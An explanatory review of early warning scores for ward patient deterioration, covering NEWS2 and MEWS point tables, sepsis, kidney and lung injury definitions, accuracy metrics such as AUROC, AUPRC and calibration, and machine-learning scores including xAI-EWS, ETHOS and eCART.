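# Machine-learning early warning scores for patient deterioration: accuracy, false alarms and explanations

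## What is an early warning score, and how is one judged?

An early warning score is a number that nurses or software calculate from a patient's measurements and that should rise before the patient deteriorates. Hospitals use these scores mainly on general wards, where most inpatients stay and staff measure vital signs only a few times a day. A traditional score adds up fixed points for pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and a few other signs. A learned score uses weights or rules that software has fitted to past patients' records, and it may also include blood tests, age and earlier diagnoses. Some scores warn of any deterioration, while others target one condition, such as sepsis, acute kidney injury or acute lung injury.

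In most studies, deterioration means that a patient moves from the ward to intensive care, or dies, within a set time. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores at seven American hospitals, using a limit of 24 hours after each score. Of 362,926 hospital stays, 16,693 (4.6%) included a deterioration. This definition is convenient because hospital records show when both events happened. But a transfer depends on doctors' decisions and probably on whether a bed is free, and a patient whom ward staff rescue in time is not counted as having deteriorated.

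### Why wards score their patients

According to the scoping review *What Evidence is Available on Rapid Response Systems Across Europe?* (2025), 59.4% of patients whose hearts stop in hospital have at least one abnormal vital sign between one and four hours beforehand, but only 13.4% have a severely abnormal one. This gap is the main reason for combining vital signs into a score. A nurse who waited for one severely abnormal sign would miss most of these patients, whereas several mild abnormalities at once may be enough to act on. Any score built from vital signs alone is still limited, because about two in five patients showed no abnormality in that window.

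Staff can also miss a slow decline because they check patients only at intervals. Ward nurses usually measure vital signs every four to eight hours, according to *Clinical evaluation of a wearable sensor for mobile monitoring of respiratory rate*, which also cites a British audit of 23,554 in-hospital cardiac arrests, of which 57% happened on wards and 5% in intensive care. Historically, warning signs were present but hospitals lacked a reliable way to act on them, according to *Implementation of a Rapid Response System in a University Hospital* (2026).

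Hospitals tie the score to an escalation rule, which sets who must come to the bedside and how fast. The highest level of response is the rapid response team, a group of critical-care staff who come to a ward patient after an alert or a call from a colleague. Nurses lead many of these teams in England and the United States. In Australia an intensive-care doctor leads the team, which is usually called a medical emergency team, according to *Rapid Response Teams in low and middle-income countries* (2025). The review *Emergency critical care* (2024) reports that at one Australian hospital low blood oxygen prompted 41% of calls, low blood pressure 28% and altered consciousness 23%. It also cites a Portuguese study in which the team spent a median of 35 minutes with the patient.

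### From vital signs to points

The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) uses five measurements: systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure figures), heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. Nurses grade consciousness by whether the patient is alert, responds to a voice, responds only to pain, or does not respond. Each measurement gets 0 to 3 points, with more points for values further from normal. A heart rate of 51 to 100 beats per minute gets 0 points, 101 to 110 gets 1, 111 to 129 gets 2, and 130 or more gets 3.

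Subbe, Kruger and colleagues, in *Validation of a modified Early Warning Score in medical admissions* (2001), tested the score on emergency patients at a Welsh district hospital. They had usable data for 673 admissions and had decided in advance, from experience, that 5 points would count as critical. Of the patients whose highest score was 5 or more, 30% later died, went to intensive or high-dependency care, or needed the cardiac arrest team, compared with 7.9% of those who never scored above 2. The doctors who decided on transfers did not know the scores, so the scores could not have caused the transfers. Only seven patients went to intensive care, too few to estimate precisely how much higher that risk was for patients with high scores.

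Hospitals each adapted scores like this one, so the same number came to mean different things at different hospitals. Britain responded with a single national score. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) is the second version; the first, NEWS, appeared in 2012. Its working party reviewed the points that existing scores gave, adjusted them by clinical opinion, and then tested the result on 198,755 sets of vital signs from 35,585 admissions. The points are therefore expert judgements that data later supported, which distinguishes a traditional score from a learned one.

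NEWS2 awards points as follows.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | ≤8 or ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 1 (%) | ≥96 | 94–95 | 92–93 | ≤91 |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 2 (%) | 88–92, or ≥93 on air | 86–87, or 93–94 on oxygen | 84–85, or 95–96 on oxygen | ≤83, or ≥97 on oxygen |
| Breathing air or extra oxygen | Air | – | Oxygen | – |
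| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | ≤90 or ≥220 |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50 or 91–110 | 111–130 | ≤40 or ≥131 |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, or not alert |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0 | ≥39.1 | ≤35.0 |

Staff use one of the two oxygen scales and cross out the other, so the total runs from 0 to 20. Scale 2, which is new in NEWS2, is for patients who retain carbon dioxide and can be harmed by too much oxygen. Most of them have chronic lung disease. Doctors aim to keep their oxygen saturation at 88 to 92%. Under the original NEWS, a patient in this range on extra oxygen scored 5, and staff could lower the score by giving more oxygen, which was dangerous. The same patient now scores 2. NEWS2 also added new confusion, which scores 3 points.

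The total then determines the response. At 0, nurses repeat the measurements at least every 12 hours. At 1 to 4, a registered nurse assesses the patient, and the measurements are then repeated every four to six hours. At 5 or 6, the patient needs hourly measurements and an urgent review by a clinician competent in acute illness. At 7 or more, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills.

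A score of 3 on any single measurement also calls for an urgent review. The original NEWS treated this the same as a total score of 5, but an analysis of a large patient dataset found that escalating on a single 3 would add 40% to the workload and catch only 3% more of the bad outcomes, so the Royal College of Physicians lowered the alert level for a single 3.

NEWS2 has known limitations. It is unsuitable for children under 16 and in pregnancy, and it may mislead in patients with spinal cord injuries, whose pulse and blood pressure fluctuate for reasons other than deterioration. It counts whether a patient is receiving oxygen but not how much, so a patient who needs more and more may gain hardly any points. This mattered a good deal during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Royal College of Physicians' page *The National Early Warning Score* tells staff to escalate any increase in a COVID-19 patient's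 oxygen needs, whatever the total score. For any patient, a clinician's concern overrides the score.

### One patient, worked through

Suppose a fully alert patient is breathing 22 times a minute, with an oxygen saturation of 95% on room air, a systolic pressure of 105, a pulse of 112 and a temperature of 38.4 °C. Under NEWS2, the breathing rate scores 2 points, the saturation 1, the blood pressure 1, the pulse 2, alertness 0 and the temperature 1. The total of 7 is high enough to trigger an emergency response, although no single measurement looks dramatic or scores 3 points.

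The score of 7 needs no separate explanation because anyone can see which vital signs produced it. Breathing and pulse account for four of the points, and oxygen saturation, blood pressure and temperature account for the other three. A nurse can check each point against the chart, retake a pulse that looks wrong, or see at the next round which sign has improved.

However, the breakdown does not show what caused the abnormal vital signs. Pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung could both produce this chart. The breakdown also gives no reason for where the cutoffs are set. If the pulse had been 110 instead of 112, the total would have been 6 and the response one grade lower.

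The same patient scores 4 on MEWS, just under its critical score. MEWS omits oxygen saturation and assigns no points for a systolic pressure between 101 and 199 or a temperature between 35 and 38.4 °C. Two transparent scores can differ for the same patient, and a reader can see exactly which rules cause the difference.

### Sepsis, kidney injury and lung injury

A score that targets one condition needs a definition of that condition that a computer can apply to a patient's record. Each definition below affects what a score can learn.

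The 2016 international consensus, known as Sepsis-3, defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's dysregulated response to an infection. Doctors measure organ dysfunction with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), scoring each of six systems from 0 to 4: the lungs (blood oxygen), clotting (platelets), the liver (bilirubin), the circulation (blood pressure and the drugs that support it), the brain (level of consciousness) and the kidneys (creatinine or urine output). An acute rise of 2 points or more in a patient with a suspected infection counts as sepsis.

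Records seldom contain the words "suspected infection", so researchers infer it from what clinicians did. Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, labelled 163,050 Danish hospital admissions this way. They counted an infection as suspected if a body-fluid sample was followed by antibiotics within 72 hours, or antibiotics were followed by a sample within 24 hours. The SOFA rise had to fall between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspicion. This rule labels patients negative if nobody suspected their infection, however ill they were, so a score trained on these labels learns partly from clinicians' suspicions.

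SOFA needs blood tests, which take time. The quick version, qSOFA, needs none. It gives one point each for a breathing rate of 22 or more, a systolic pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state (a score below 15, the maximum, on the Glasgow Coma Scale). Two or more points mark a patient with an infection as high-risk. The patient in the worked example would have only one point, for breathing rate. The Royal College of Physicians cites a study at 30 emergency departments in which 24% of patients with two or more points died, compared with 3% of those with fewer. For wards that already use NEWS2, the College prefers a NEWS2 total of 5 or more, with a known or likely infection, as the signal to consider sepsis.

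Acute kidney injury (AKI) is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors usually recognise it by creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear from the blood. Under the criteria of KDIGO, an international body that writes kidney guidelines, a patient has AKI if any one of these is true:

- Creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dl (26.5 µmol/l) within 48 hours, for example from 80 to 107 µmol/l.
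- Creatinine reaches 1.5 times the patient's usual level within seven days, for example 120 when the usual level is 80.
- Urine output stays below 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours. For a patient of 70 kg that is less than 35 ml an hour.

Many studies drop the urine criterion. Lauritsen and colleagues had no urine measurements and used creatinine alone, with the patient's average over the previous year as the usual level. Creatinine rises long after the kidney has begun to fail, so a score that predicts AKI a day ahead is predicting when the creatinine test will show the injury, which may already be under way.

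Acute lung injury (ALI) is a sudden failure of the lungs to oxygenate the blood. Clinicians measure it by dividing the oxygen pressure in arterial blood (PaO2, in mmHg) by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes (FiO2, 0.21 in room air). A healthy person has a ratio of around 450. A 1994 consensus defined ALI as a ratio of 300 or below and called the condition acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) at 200 or below. The 2012 Berlin definition dropped the term ALI and called the whole range ARDS, which is mild above 200, moderate above 100 and up to 200, and severe at 100 or below. A patient with an oxygen pressure of 75 mmHg while breathing 50% oxygen has a ratio of 150, which is moderate. The Berlin definition also requires onset within a week of a known cause, shadows on images of both lungs, a minimum level of breathing support, and fluid in the lungs that heart failure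 cannot fully explain.

Here too, the label in a study may differ from the condition it stands for. The Danish records had no PaO2/FiO2 ratios, so Lauritsen and colleagues counted an admission as acute lung injury (ALI) whenever the patient received breathing support through a mask. Doctors also give that support for flare-ups of chronic lung disease and for heart failure. A score trained on this label therefore predicts a treatment, and predicts lung injury only indirectly.

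### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stays and 50 end in deterioration. At some threshold, a score flags 160 stays, including 40 of those 50.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the score flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the score does not flag, here 830 of 950, or 87%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are followed by the condition, here 40 of 160, or 25%. Number needed to evaluate is 1 divided by PPV, so in this example staff must assess four patients to find one true case. PPV is usually lower on real wards. When Edelson and colleagues set all six scores to the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5, the PPVs ranged from 6.3% to 17.3%, or roughly 6 to 16 assessments for each true case.

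A lower threshold catches more patients and gives an earlier warning, but it also raises more false alarms. Lead time is the time between the first alert and the event. A patient who first crosses the threshold at 2 a.m. and goes to intensive care at 10 a.m. has a lead time of eight hours. In the American comparison, the median lead time for NEWS was 31 hours at a threshold of 5 and 8 hours at a threshold of 7. Lead times varied widely. At a threshold of 7, a quarter of the deteriorations had a first alert 63 hours or more in advance, so early that the alert and the event may have had different causes. At least another quarter had a lead time of zero, the value the researchers entered when the score had never reached the threshold.

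All these figures depend on whether researchers count whole stays or individual scores, and figures from the two methods cannot be compared. A patient who stays four days and is scored every six hours has 16 scores. Researchers can judge the stay once, usually by its highest score (encounter-level evaluation), or judge each of the 16 scores (prediction-level evaluation). If only the last two scores before a transfer were high, the stay is a success at the encounter level. At the prediction level, with a 24-hour horizon, all four scores in the day before the transfer should have been high, so the same stay has two hits and two misses.

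### One number for all thresholds

Researchers who want to compare scores without choosing a threshold usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of patients without the condition who are wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. NEWS2 had an AUROC of 0.831 in the study by Edelson and colleagues, so it ranked the deteriorating patient higher in about 83 of 100 such pairs.

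A score's AUROC depends on where the score is used and which outcome it predicts. Mitsunaga, Hasegawa and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*, studied 2,204 patients aged 65 or over who came by ambulance to one Japanese hospital. With measurements from the emergency department, NEWS had a useful AUROC of 0.789 for death in hospital. With the ambulance crews' measurements, the AUROC was 0.678 for death in hospital and a nearly worthless 0.559 for hospital admission. Vital signs were missing for 42% of patients in the ambulance and 27% in the department. The researchers filled the gaps statistically, so the missing data may explain part of the difference.

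The AUROC has another weakness, which matters more for scores that target one condition. It combines sensitivity and specificity, and neither of them depends on how many patients are ill. Take the invented hospital again, with the same sensitivity and specificity, but let only 5 of the 1,000 patients have the condition. The score now catches 4 of them and wrongly flags about 126 others. PPV drops from 25% to 3%, and staff must assess more than 30 patients to find one. The AUROC can stay exactly where it was. Healthy patients are so numerous that a small share of them outnumbers all the sick, and the AUROC registers only the share. (What such alarms cost a ward is a subject for later.)

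The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) shows the problem. Precision is another word for PPV and recall for sensitivity, and the area is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity. A score that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of patients who have the condition, 0.05 if 5% do. In the Danish data, 2.44% of admissions involved sepsis. A day before onset, the learned score of Lauritsen and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.80 but an AUPRC of only 0.08. That AUPRC is about three times what guessing would give, but it still means that, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, more than nine in ten flags were wrong. At onset, the AUROC was 0.92 and the AUPRC was 0.43.

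Neither area measures calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the actual frequency of events. If a score is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk will go on to have the event. Statisticians often check this by sorting patients into bands of predicted risk and comparing the expected and actual number of events in each band. A score can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If a programmer halved every risk from a well-calibrated score, the order of the patients, and therefore the AUROC, would not change, but the risks would be too low. Lauritsen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they repeated the records of sick patients during training. Performance stayed the same, but the predicted risks spread over a wider range. Calibration is rarely a concern with NEWS2 because nobody reads 7 points as a 7% risk, but readers may take a figure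 such as "78% risk of AKI" from a learned score literally.

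## How does a learned system turn a patient record into a risk score?

Developers of a learned score start from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. They choose an outcome to predict, decide at which moments of the stay to predict it, and turn each record into numbers. Software then searches for the weights or rules that best separate the patients who had the outcome from those who did not. Finally, someone sets the risk level at which staff get an alert. Some of these choices change the reported accuracy far more than the type of model does.

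xAI-EWS, a Danish system that Lauritsen and colleagues described in 2020, is a good worked example because their description covers nearly every step. The model is small by today's standards, but developers still follow the same steps.

### Choosing the outcome and the moment

xAI-EWS predicts sepsis, AKI and ALI, using labels that rest on cultures and antibiotics, on creatinine, and on breathing support. Of the 163,050 admissions, 2.44% involved sepsis, 0.75% AKI and 1.68% ALI. Even this large dataset therefore held only about 1,200 cases of AKI to learn from.

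Many other labels also record what doctors decided to do. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) counts an intensive-care patient as deteriorating if, within 24 hours, the patient dies, or doctors start a drug that raises blood pressure or put the patient on a ventilator.

Developers must also choose when the model makes its prediction. The Danish team trained separate models to predict each illness 0, 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours before its onset. Patients who never fell ill have no onset, so the team gave each of them a random one. This makes comparison easy, but a ward cannot time its predictions this way because nobody there knows when the onset will be. In daily use, the system has to calculate a score every few hours, or whenever a nurse enters new measurements.

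### Building the inputs

A model needs the same inputs, in the same layout, for every patient. xAI-EWS uses 27 blood tests and six vital signs from the 24 hours before the prediction (the observation window). The software splits the window into hours and averages each hour's readings, so pulse readings of 96 and 104 in the same hour become 100. The result is a grid with 33 rows, one for each input, and 24 columns, one for each hour. Emergency doctors picked the 33 inputs to keep the model simple enough to discuss, and the researchers accepted that more inputs might have made it more accurate.

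Most of the grid is empty. The average admission had 39 laboratory measurements, and the blood-test part of the grid has 648 cells. Even if all 39 fell within one window, 94% of those cells would be empty.

Developers usually fill gaps in a record by carrying the last value forward. In *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025) did this for most of their 55 inputs, but let lactate and blood gas results expire after 24 hours because they go out of date quickly. If a patient had no earlier value, they used the median across all patients. This assumes that an untested patient is typical, which is often reasonable because staff tend to skip tests for patients who look well. Some software doesn't need the gaps filled. For example, XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted decision trees, learns from the training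 data how to treat missing values.

A missing test result in a patient's record can carry information, and so can the fact that somebody ordered a test. *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ETHOS, a model trained on the records of a Boston hospital. Doctors often measure lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, because they fear shock or sepsis. In one patient's record, the entry for a lactate test raised the estimated risk of death, intensive care or a long stay from 0.41 to 0.56 before the model had processed the result. The result was high, between the 80th and 90th percentiles, but it lowered the estimate, probably because 0.56 already reflected the possibility of an even higher result.

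The lactate order was a clue to the patient's risk, but its meaning depends on when doctors at that hospital order the test. If the hospital began to measure lactate in every new patient, the order would no longer mean that a doctor was worried, and a model trained on the old records would overestimate the risk.

### Fitting the model

Logistic regression is the simplest of the common methods. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). Suppose the fitted sum is −7 + 0.15 × breaths per minute + 0.01 × pulse. A patient with 22 breaths per minute and a pulse of 112 gets a sum of −2.58 and a risk of about 7%. At 30 breaths per minute with the same pulse, the risk is about 20%. Each extra breath per minute adds 0.15 to the sum, whether the rate goes from 8 to 9 or from 28 to 29. That is medically wrong,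 because very slow breathing is dangerous too. Developers have to notice this problem themselves, and they can fix it by splitting the input into bands, as NEWS2 does.

Gradient-boosted trees find such bands on their own. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests, for example whether the breathing rate is above 24 and, if so, whether albumin (a blood protein) is low. Each path ends in a number. The software builds a crude first tree, fits a second to the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of trees. It then adds up their numbers to get the risk. Trees also pick up combinations, such as a fast pulse that matters more when blood pressure is low. eCART, one of the scores that Edelson and colleagues compared, uses boosted trees. In *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission*, boosted trees were consistently more accurate than logistic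 regression, including on patients outside the development data.

Tree models take a fixed list of inputs, so developers have to summarise changes over time by hand. GB-Vital, a boosted tree model that the Danish team rebuilt for comparison, uses six vital signs. For each sign, it takes the hourly averages from the last three hours and the two changes between them, giving 30 inputs in total.

Neural networks for sequences can take the whole grid as input. A neural network consists of layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each layer that lets it represent curves and combinations. Recurrent networks, which Kotula and colleagues used, process one time step after another and carry a running summary forward. xAI-EWS instead uses a temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along the 24 hours. Each filter in the first layer is a set of weights covering four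 consecutive hours of all 33 inputs. After training, one filter might give a high output when the pulse rises while blood pressure falls. The output for a given hour depends only on that hour and earlier ones.

Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier layers, and some of them skip hours in order to span a longer stretch. After three blocks of layers, an output can depend on up to 31 hours, which more than covers the window. The network then averages each filter's output over time, and one last weighted sum gives a risk between 0 and 100%. (A separate module divides that risk among the inputs as an explanation.)

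Training starts from random weights. The software predicts the risk for 200 samples at a time, compares the predictions with the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the error. Training took about half an hour on one graphics processor. The researchers repeated it five times, each time holding back a different 10% of the data for testing. They kept each person's admissions together, because 66,288 people accounted for the 163,050 admissions and testing a network on patients it had trained on could inflate its score.

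### What the Danish system achieved

The table gives averages over the five rounds. For the comparison scores, we averaged the round-by-round results that Lauritsen and colleagues published. The MEWS in the table is a Danish variant.

| Condition | Hours before onset | xAI-EWS, AUROC | GB-Vital, AUROC | SOFA, AUROC | MEWS, AUROC | xAI-EWS, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
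| Sepsis | 24 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| AKI | 0 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| AKI | 24 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| ALI | 0 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| ALI | 24 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

xAI-EWS had the highest AUROC in every row, but its lead varies a lot. A day before sepsis it barely beat GB-Vital, which had only three hours of vital signs to work with. For ALI, GB-Vital did worse than MEWS, perhaps because its design comes from a sepsis detector. The comparison also changes two things at once. The network had blood tests and a full day of history as well as a different architecture, so these figures cannot show how much of the gain came from the network itself.

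The results for xAI-EWS at onset partly reflect illness that the blood tests already show, because some of its 33 inputs are also used to define the illness. Creatinine is an input and also defines AKI. Several components of SOFA, such as platelets and bilirubin, are inputs too, and a rise in SOFA is half of the definition of sepsis.

For sepsis, AUPRC falls from 0.43 at onset to 0.08 a day earlier, while AUROC still looks acceptable. Sepsis flags raised a day ahead would give doctors the most time to act, but they are the least reliable. For ALI, AUPRC stayed at 0.23, possibly because the label also covers flare-ups of chronic lung disease, in which breathing is often abnormal well in advance.

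### Setting the alert threshold

AUROC and AUPRC can be calculated without choosing an alert threshold, but a ward has to choose one. Kotula and colleagues predicted death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours and reported results when a fixed share of all observations triggered alerts. With the riskiest 5% flagged, their best model at that setting had a PPV of 12.5% and a sensitivity of 52%. With 15% flagged, the same model's sensitivity rose to 71%, but its PPV fell to 5.7%, which raised the number needed to evaluate from 8 to about 18.

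Developers should choose the threshold on one set of patients and measure performance on another, or the result will look better than it is. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) does this, using the threshold with the highest F1, a kind of average of PPV and sensitivity. For a boosted-tree model that predicts death in hospital, that threshold was a risk of 18.5%. The PPV was 34% and the sensitivity 29%, so the model would have missed about seven in ten deaths. F1 gives PPV and sensitivity equal weight, but a hospital may prefer to accept more false alarms to miss fewer deaths.

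### One dataset, four sets of results

The choice of prediction times gets too little attention. In *The Consequences of the Framing of Machine Learning Risk Prediction Models*, Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) trained XGBoost in four ways on 19,976 admissions to one Danish hospital, 6.25% of them with sepsis. The four versions used the same blood tests and vital signs and differed only in the rule for when to make a prediction, which the researchers call the framing.

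| When the model makes a prediction | AUROC | AUPRC (average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| At a fixed time before onset | 0.82 | 0.385 |
| At regular intervals throughout the stay | 0.78 | 0.007 |
| At regular intervals, once a condition such as a SOFA above 0 is met | 0.74 | 0.009 |
| Each time staff carry out an early warning assessment | 0.76 | 0.014 |

AUROC varies modestly, while AUPRC varies more than fiftyfold, mostly because the share of positive samples differs. When predictions are made at a fixed time before onset, each admission supplies one sample, and about one in 16 is positive. Predictions at regular intervals add many samples from hours in which nothing was about to happen, and the ratio of positive to negative samples fell as low as 1 to 750. Random guessing would score an AUPRC of about 0.06 with the fixed time and 0.001 at the lowest ratio. If that ratio belongs to the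 regular intervals, both models beat guessing by a factor of five or six. Only the AUPRC from regular intervals resembles what nurses would experience.

xAI-EWS used a fixed time before onset, so its AUPRC of 0.43 is not a forecast of how it would perform on a ward. It was in plentiful company. Of the 19 published sepsis models that Lauritsen and colleagues classified, nine used some version of the same framing. Many also came from intensive care, where up to a third of patients have sepsis and monitors record continuously. Wards have far fewer measurements and far less sepsis, so a model moved there from intensive care could produce a flood of false alarms.

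The framing also affected what the models learned and the quality of their data. The model with a fixed time before onset wrongly treated high oxygen saturation as a sign of sepsis, while the other three did not. Heart rate was missing from 37% of samples taken at regular intervals but from none of those tied to a staff assessment, and the model built on staff assessments made more use of changes over time. Using staff assessments comes closest to how wards work, but it indirectly includes clinicians' judgement, because a doctor decides how often each patient needs an assessment.

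### When the record gives the answer away

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs reveal the outcome in a way that will not help in practice. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics, and the patient's SOFA score rises at 6 p.m. A model that takes the antibiotic order as an input can accurately "predict" sepsis four hours ahead, but its alert only repeats the doctor's suspicion. The usual research definition of sepsis makes the problem worse because antibiotics are part of the label. xAI-EWS avoids this form of leakage because its inputs are blood results and vital signs, without drugs.

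Other leaks involve information from the future. Hospital coders often add diagnosis codes after discharge, and poorly written software may fill in a missing measurement with one taken after the moment of prediction. A model that relies on either will do well in a study but fail once the hospital switches it on, because that information does not exist yet when the model makes its prediction. Kotula and colleagues avoided this by using only current and past values.

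Treatments produce subtler cases. In the ETHOS example, the code for inserting a breathing tube pushed the estimated risk of intensive care to nearly 1. Renc and colleagues point out that such a jump comes too late to guide treatment and should count as a marker of severity in hindsight. In one of Kotula and colleagues' models, "nothing by mouth" was among the most important terms from doctors' and nurses' notes. Staff commonly write this when they expect a patient to need an operation or a breathing tube, so the term may partly reflect a decision already taken.

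Developers cannot remove every input that reflects clinical judgement, because that would rule out most blood tests. But they can check how well a score performs before staff have taken the first culture or ordered the first antibiotic. If its accuracy falls sharply when tested this way, the score was relying mostly on signs of what clinicians already suspected.

### Models pretrained on health records

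Apart from ETHOS, the models described so far learn from past cases labelled with the outcome they are meant to predict. Since about 2020, researchers have increasingly borrowed a method from language models. They first train a large network on whole health records without labels, usually to predict the next entry, and then apply it to particular outcomes. They hope the network will learn general patterns of illness from millions of patients, including those who never had the outcome being predicted.

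ETHOS converts a patient's diagnoses, drugs, test results and the time between them into a sequence of codes. It learned from the sequences of 269,741 patients to generate the codes that come next. To estimate a risk, it generates at least 100 possible futures for a patient. If 12 out of 100 include intensive care, the estimated risk is 12%. ETHOS can also use the same futures to estimate the risk of death or the length of stay, without retraining.

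ETHOS improved on boosted trees by uneven amounts. Renc and colleagues compared it with XGBoost at hospital admission. The AUROCs barely differed for intensive care (0.927 against 0.918), but ETHOS had a clearer lead for death in hospital (0.936 against 0.887). The gap was much wider in the emergency department for predicting death or intensive care within 12 hours of triage, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.814 and AUPRCs of 0.649 and 0.420. But another boosted-tree model reached an AUROC of 0.884 on that task, so part of the gap reflects a weak baseline. All these patients came from one hospital, and the researchers call the clinical impact uncertain.

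Results elsewhere are similarly mixed. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports results for CLMBR, an earlier pretrained model, on a shared set of prediction tasks. For admission to intensive care, CLMBR had an AUROC of 0.848, against 0.799 for boosted trees and 0.701 for logistic regression. For new diagnoses the order reversed, with logistic regression averaging 0.749, boosted trees 0.719 and CLMBR 0.707. Pretraining seems to help most where local data are scarce, which would suit a small hospital better than a large network with years of records. In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025), a pretrained model predicted death better than models trained from scratch, particularly with fewer than 5,000 examples.

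The largest of these efforts is Comet, from the American health-records company Epic. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained it on 118 million patients and compared it on 78 tasks with models built for each task, including XGBoost. Comet generally matched or beat them, and larger versions did better. It did worse than them on every diagnosis tested in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the team could not explain why. Many of the tasks involve predicting events, such as a stroke, one to three years ahead, so the results are weak evidence of how well Comet would predict a ward patient's next 24 hours.

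Generating many futures for every prediction also takes a lot of computation, which matters for a score that has to be updated all day. *EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a model that takes the question and the patient's history as input and estimates the answer directly. On two of three datasets, its average AUROC was 14.3% and 12.7% higher than that of a model that generates futures, and on the smallest the two were about equal. The comparison was with another pretrained model, so it doesn't show how much EveryQuery improves on boosted trees.

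General language models can also read a record written out as text, but they appear to need some adaptation to medical data. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, a language model without training on the task had an F1 of 0.087 for predicting death in hospital, compared with 0.314 for XGBoost. A version adapted to health records had the highest F1 on all four tasks. *MedJev* (2026) describes a medical model that reached an AUROC of 0.926 for death in hospital without any training on that outcome, but XGBoost beat it by 0.064 at predicting which emergency patients would be admitted.

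Adding doctors' and nurses' notes to a network's structured data made little difference in a study by Kotula and colleagues, even though notes record worries that no blood test shows. The team extracted medical terms from the notes and combined them with the structured data in five ways, using 284,302 ward patients from Chicago for development and 248,055 from Wisconsin for validation. Without notes, the network had an AUROC of 0.870 and an AUPRC of 0.199. The best AUPRC with notes was 0.208, but that model's AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.859. The terms may have repeated what the vital signs and blood tests already showed. Extracting terms instead of using the full text could also easily have lost a phrase such as "looks worse than this morning".

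In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026), a neural network and XGBoost predicted death in intensive care about equally well from the same routine data, with AUROCs of 0.846 and 0.842. Adding the raw heart tracing (ECG) made a bigger difference, raising the network's AUROC to 0.881. But for death within one day, the network did much better than XGBoost on routine data alone (0.893 against 0.820), and adding the ECG helped little.

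## Do learned scores predict deterioration better than traditional ones?

The best learned scores rank ward patients by risk more accurately than NEWS, but some widely used ones do not. How much a ward gains from the better ranking is less certain, and two large studies found very different benefits. In seven American hospitals, a learned score found almost as many deteriorating patients as NEWS while flagging over a third fewer patients. In 15 Danish hospitals, another learned score of the same type (boosted trees) added about two correct predictions of death per 10,000 patients.

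### Six scores on the same wards

Edelson and colleagues compared three traditional scores (MEWS, NEWS and NEWS2) and three proprietary learned scores (eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index), using records from the Yale New Haven Health System between 2019 and 2023. They matched all six scores by time, drew one random moment from each stay to calculate the AUROC, and repeated the draw 100 times.

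Because the scores use different scales, the lower threshold for each was set to match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5, and the higher one to match the specificity of a NEWS of 7. In the table, PPV is calculated from individual scores, while the shares flagged and found are calculated from whole stays.

| Score | AUROC | PPV, lower threshold | Stays flagged, lower | Deteriorations found, lower | Stays flagged, higher | Deteriorations found, higher | Median lead time, higher |
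|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 20.3% | 83.8% | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 29.5% | 82.2% | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 31.8% | 84.2% | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 21.0% | 70.7% | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 33.5% | 82.0% | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
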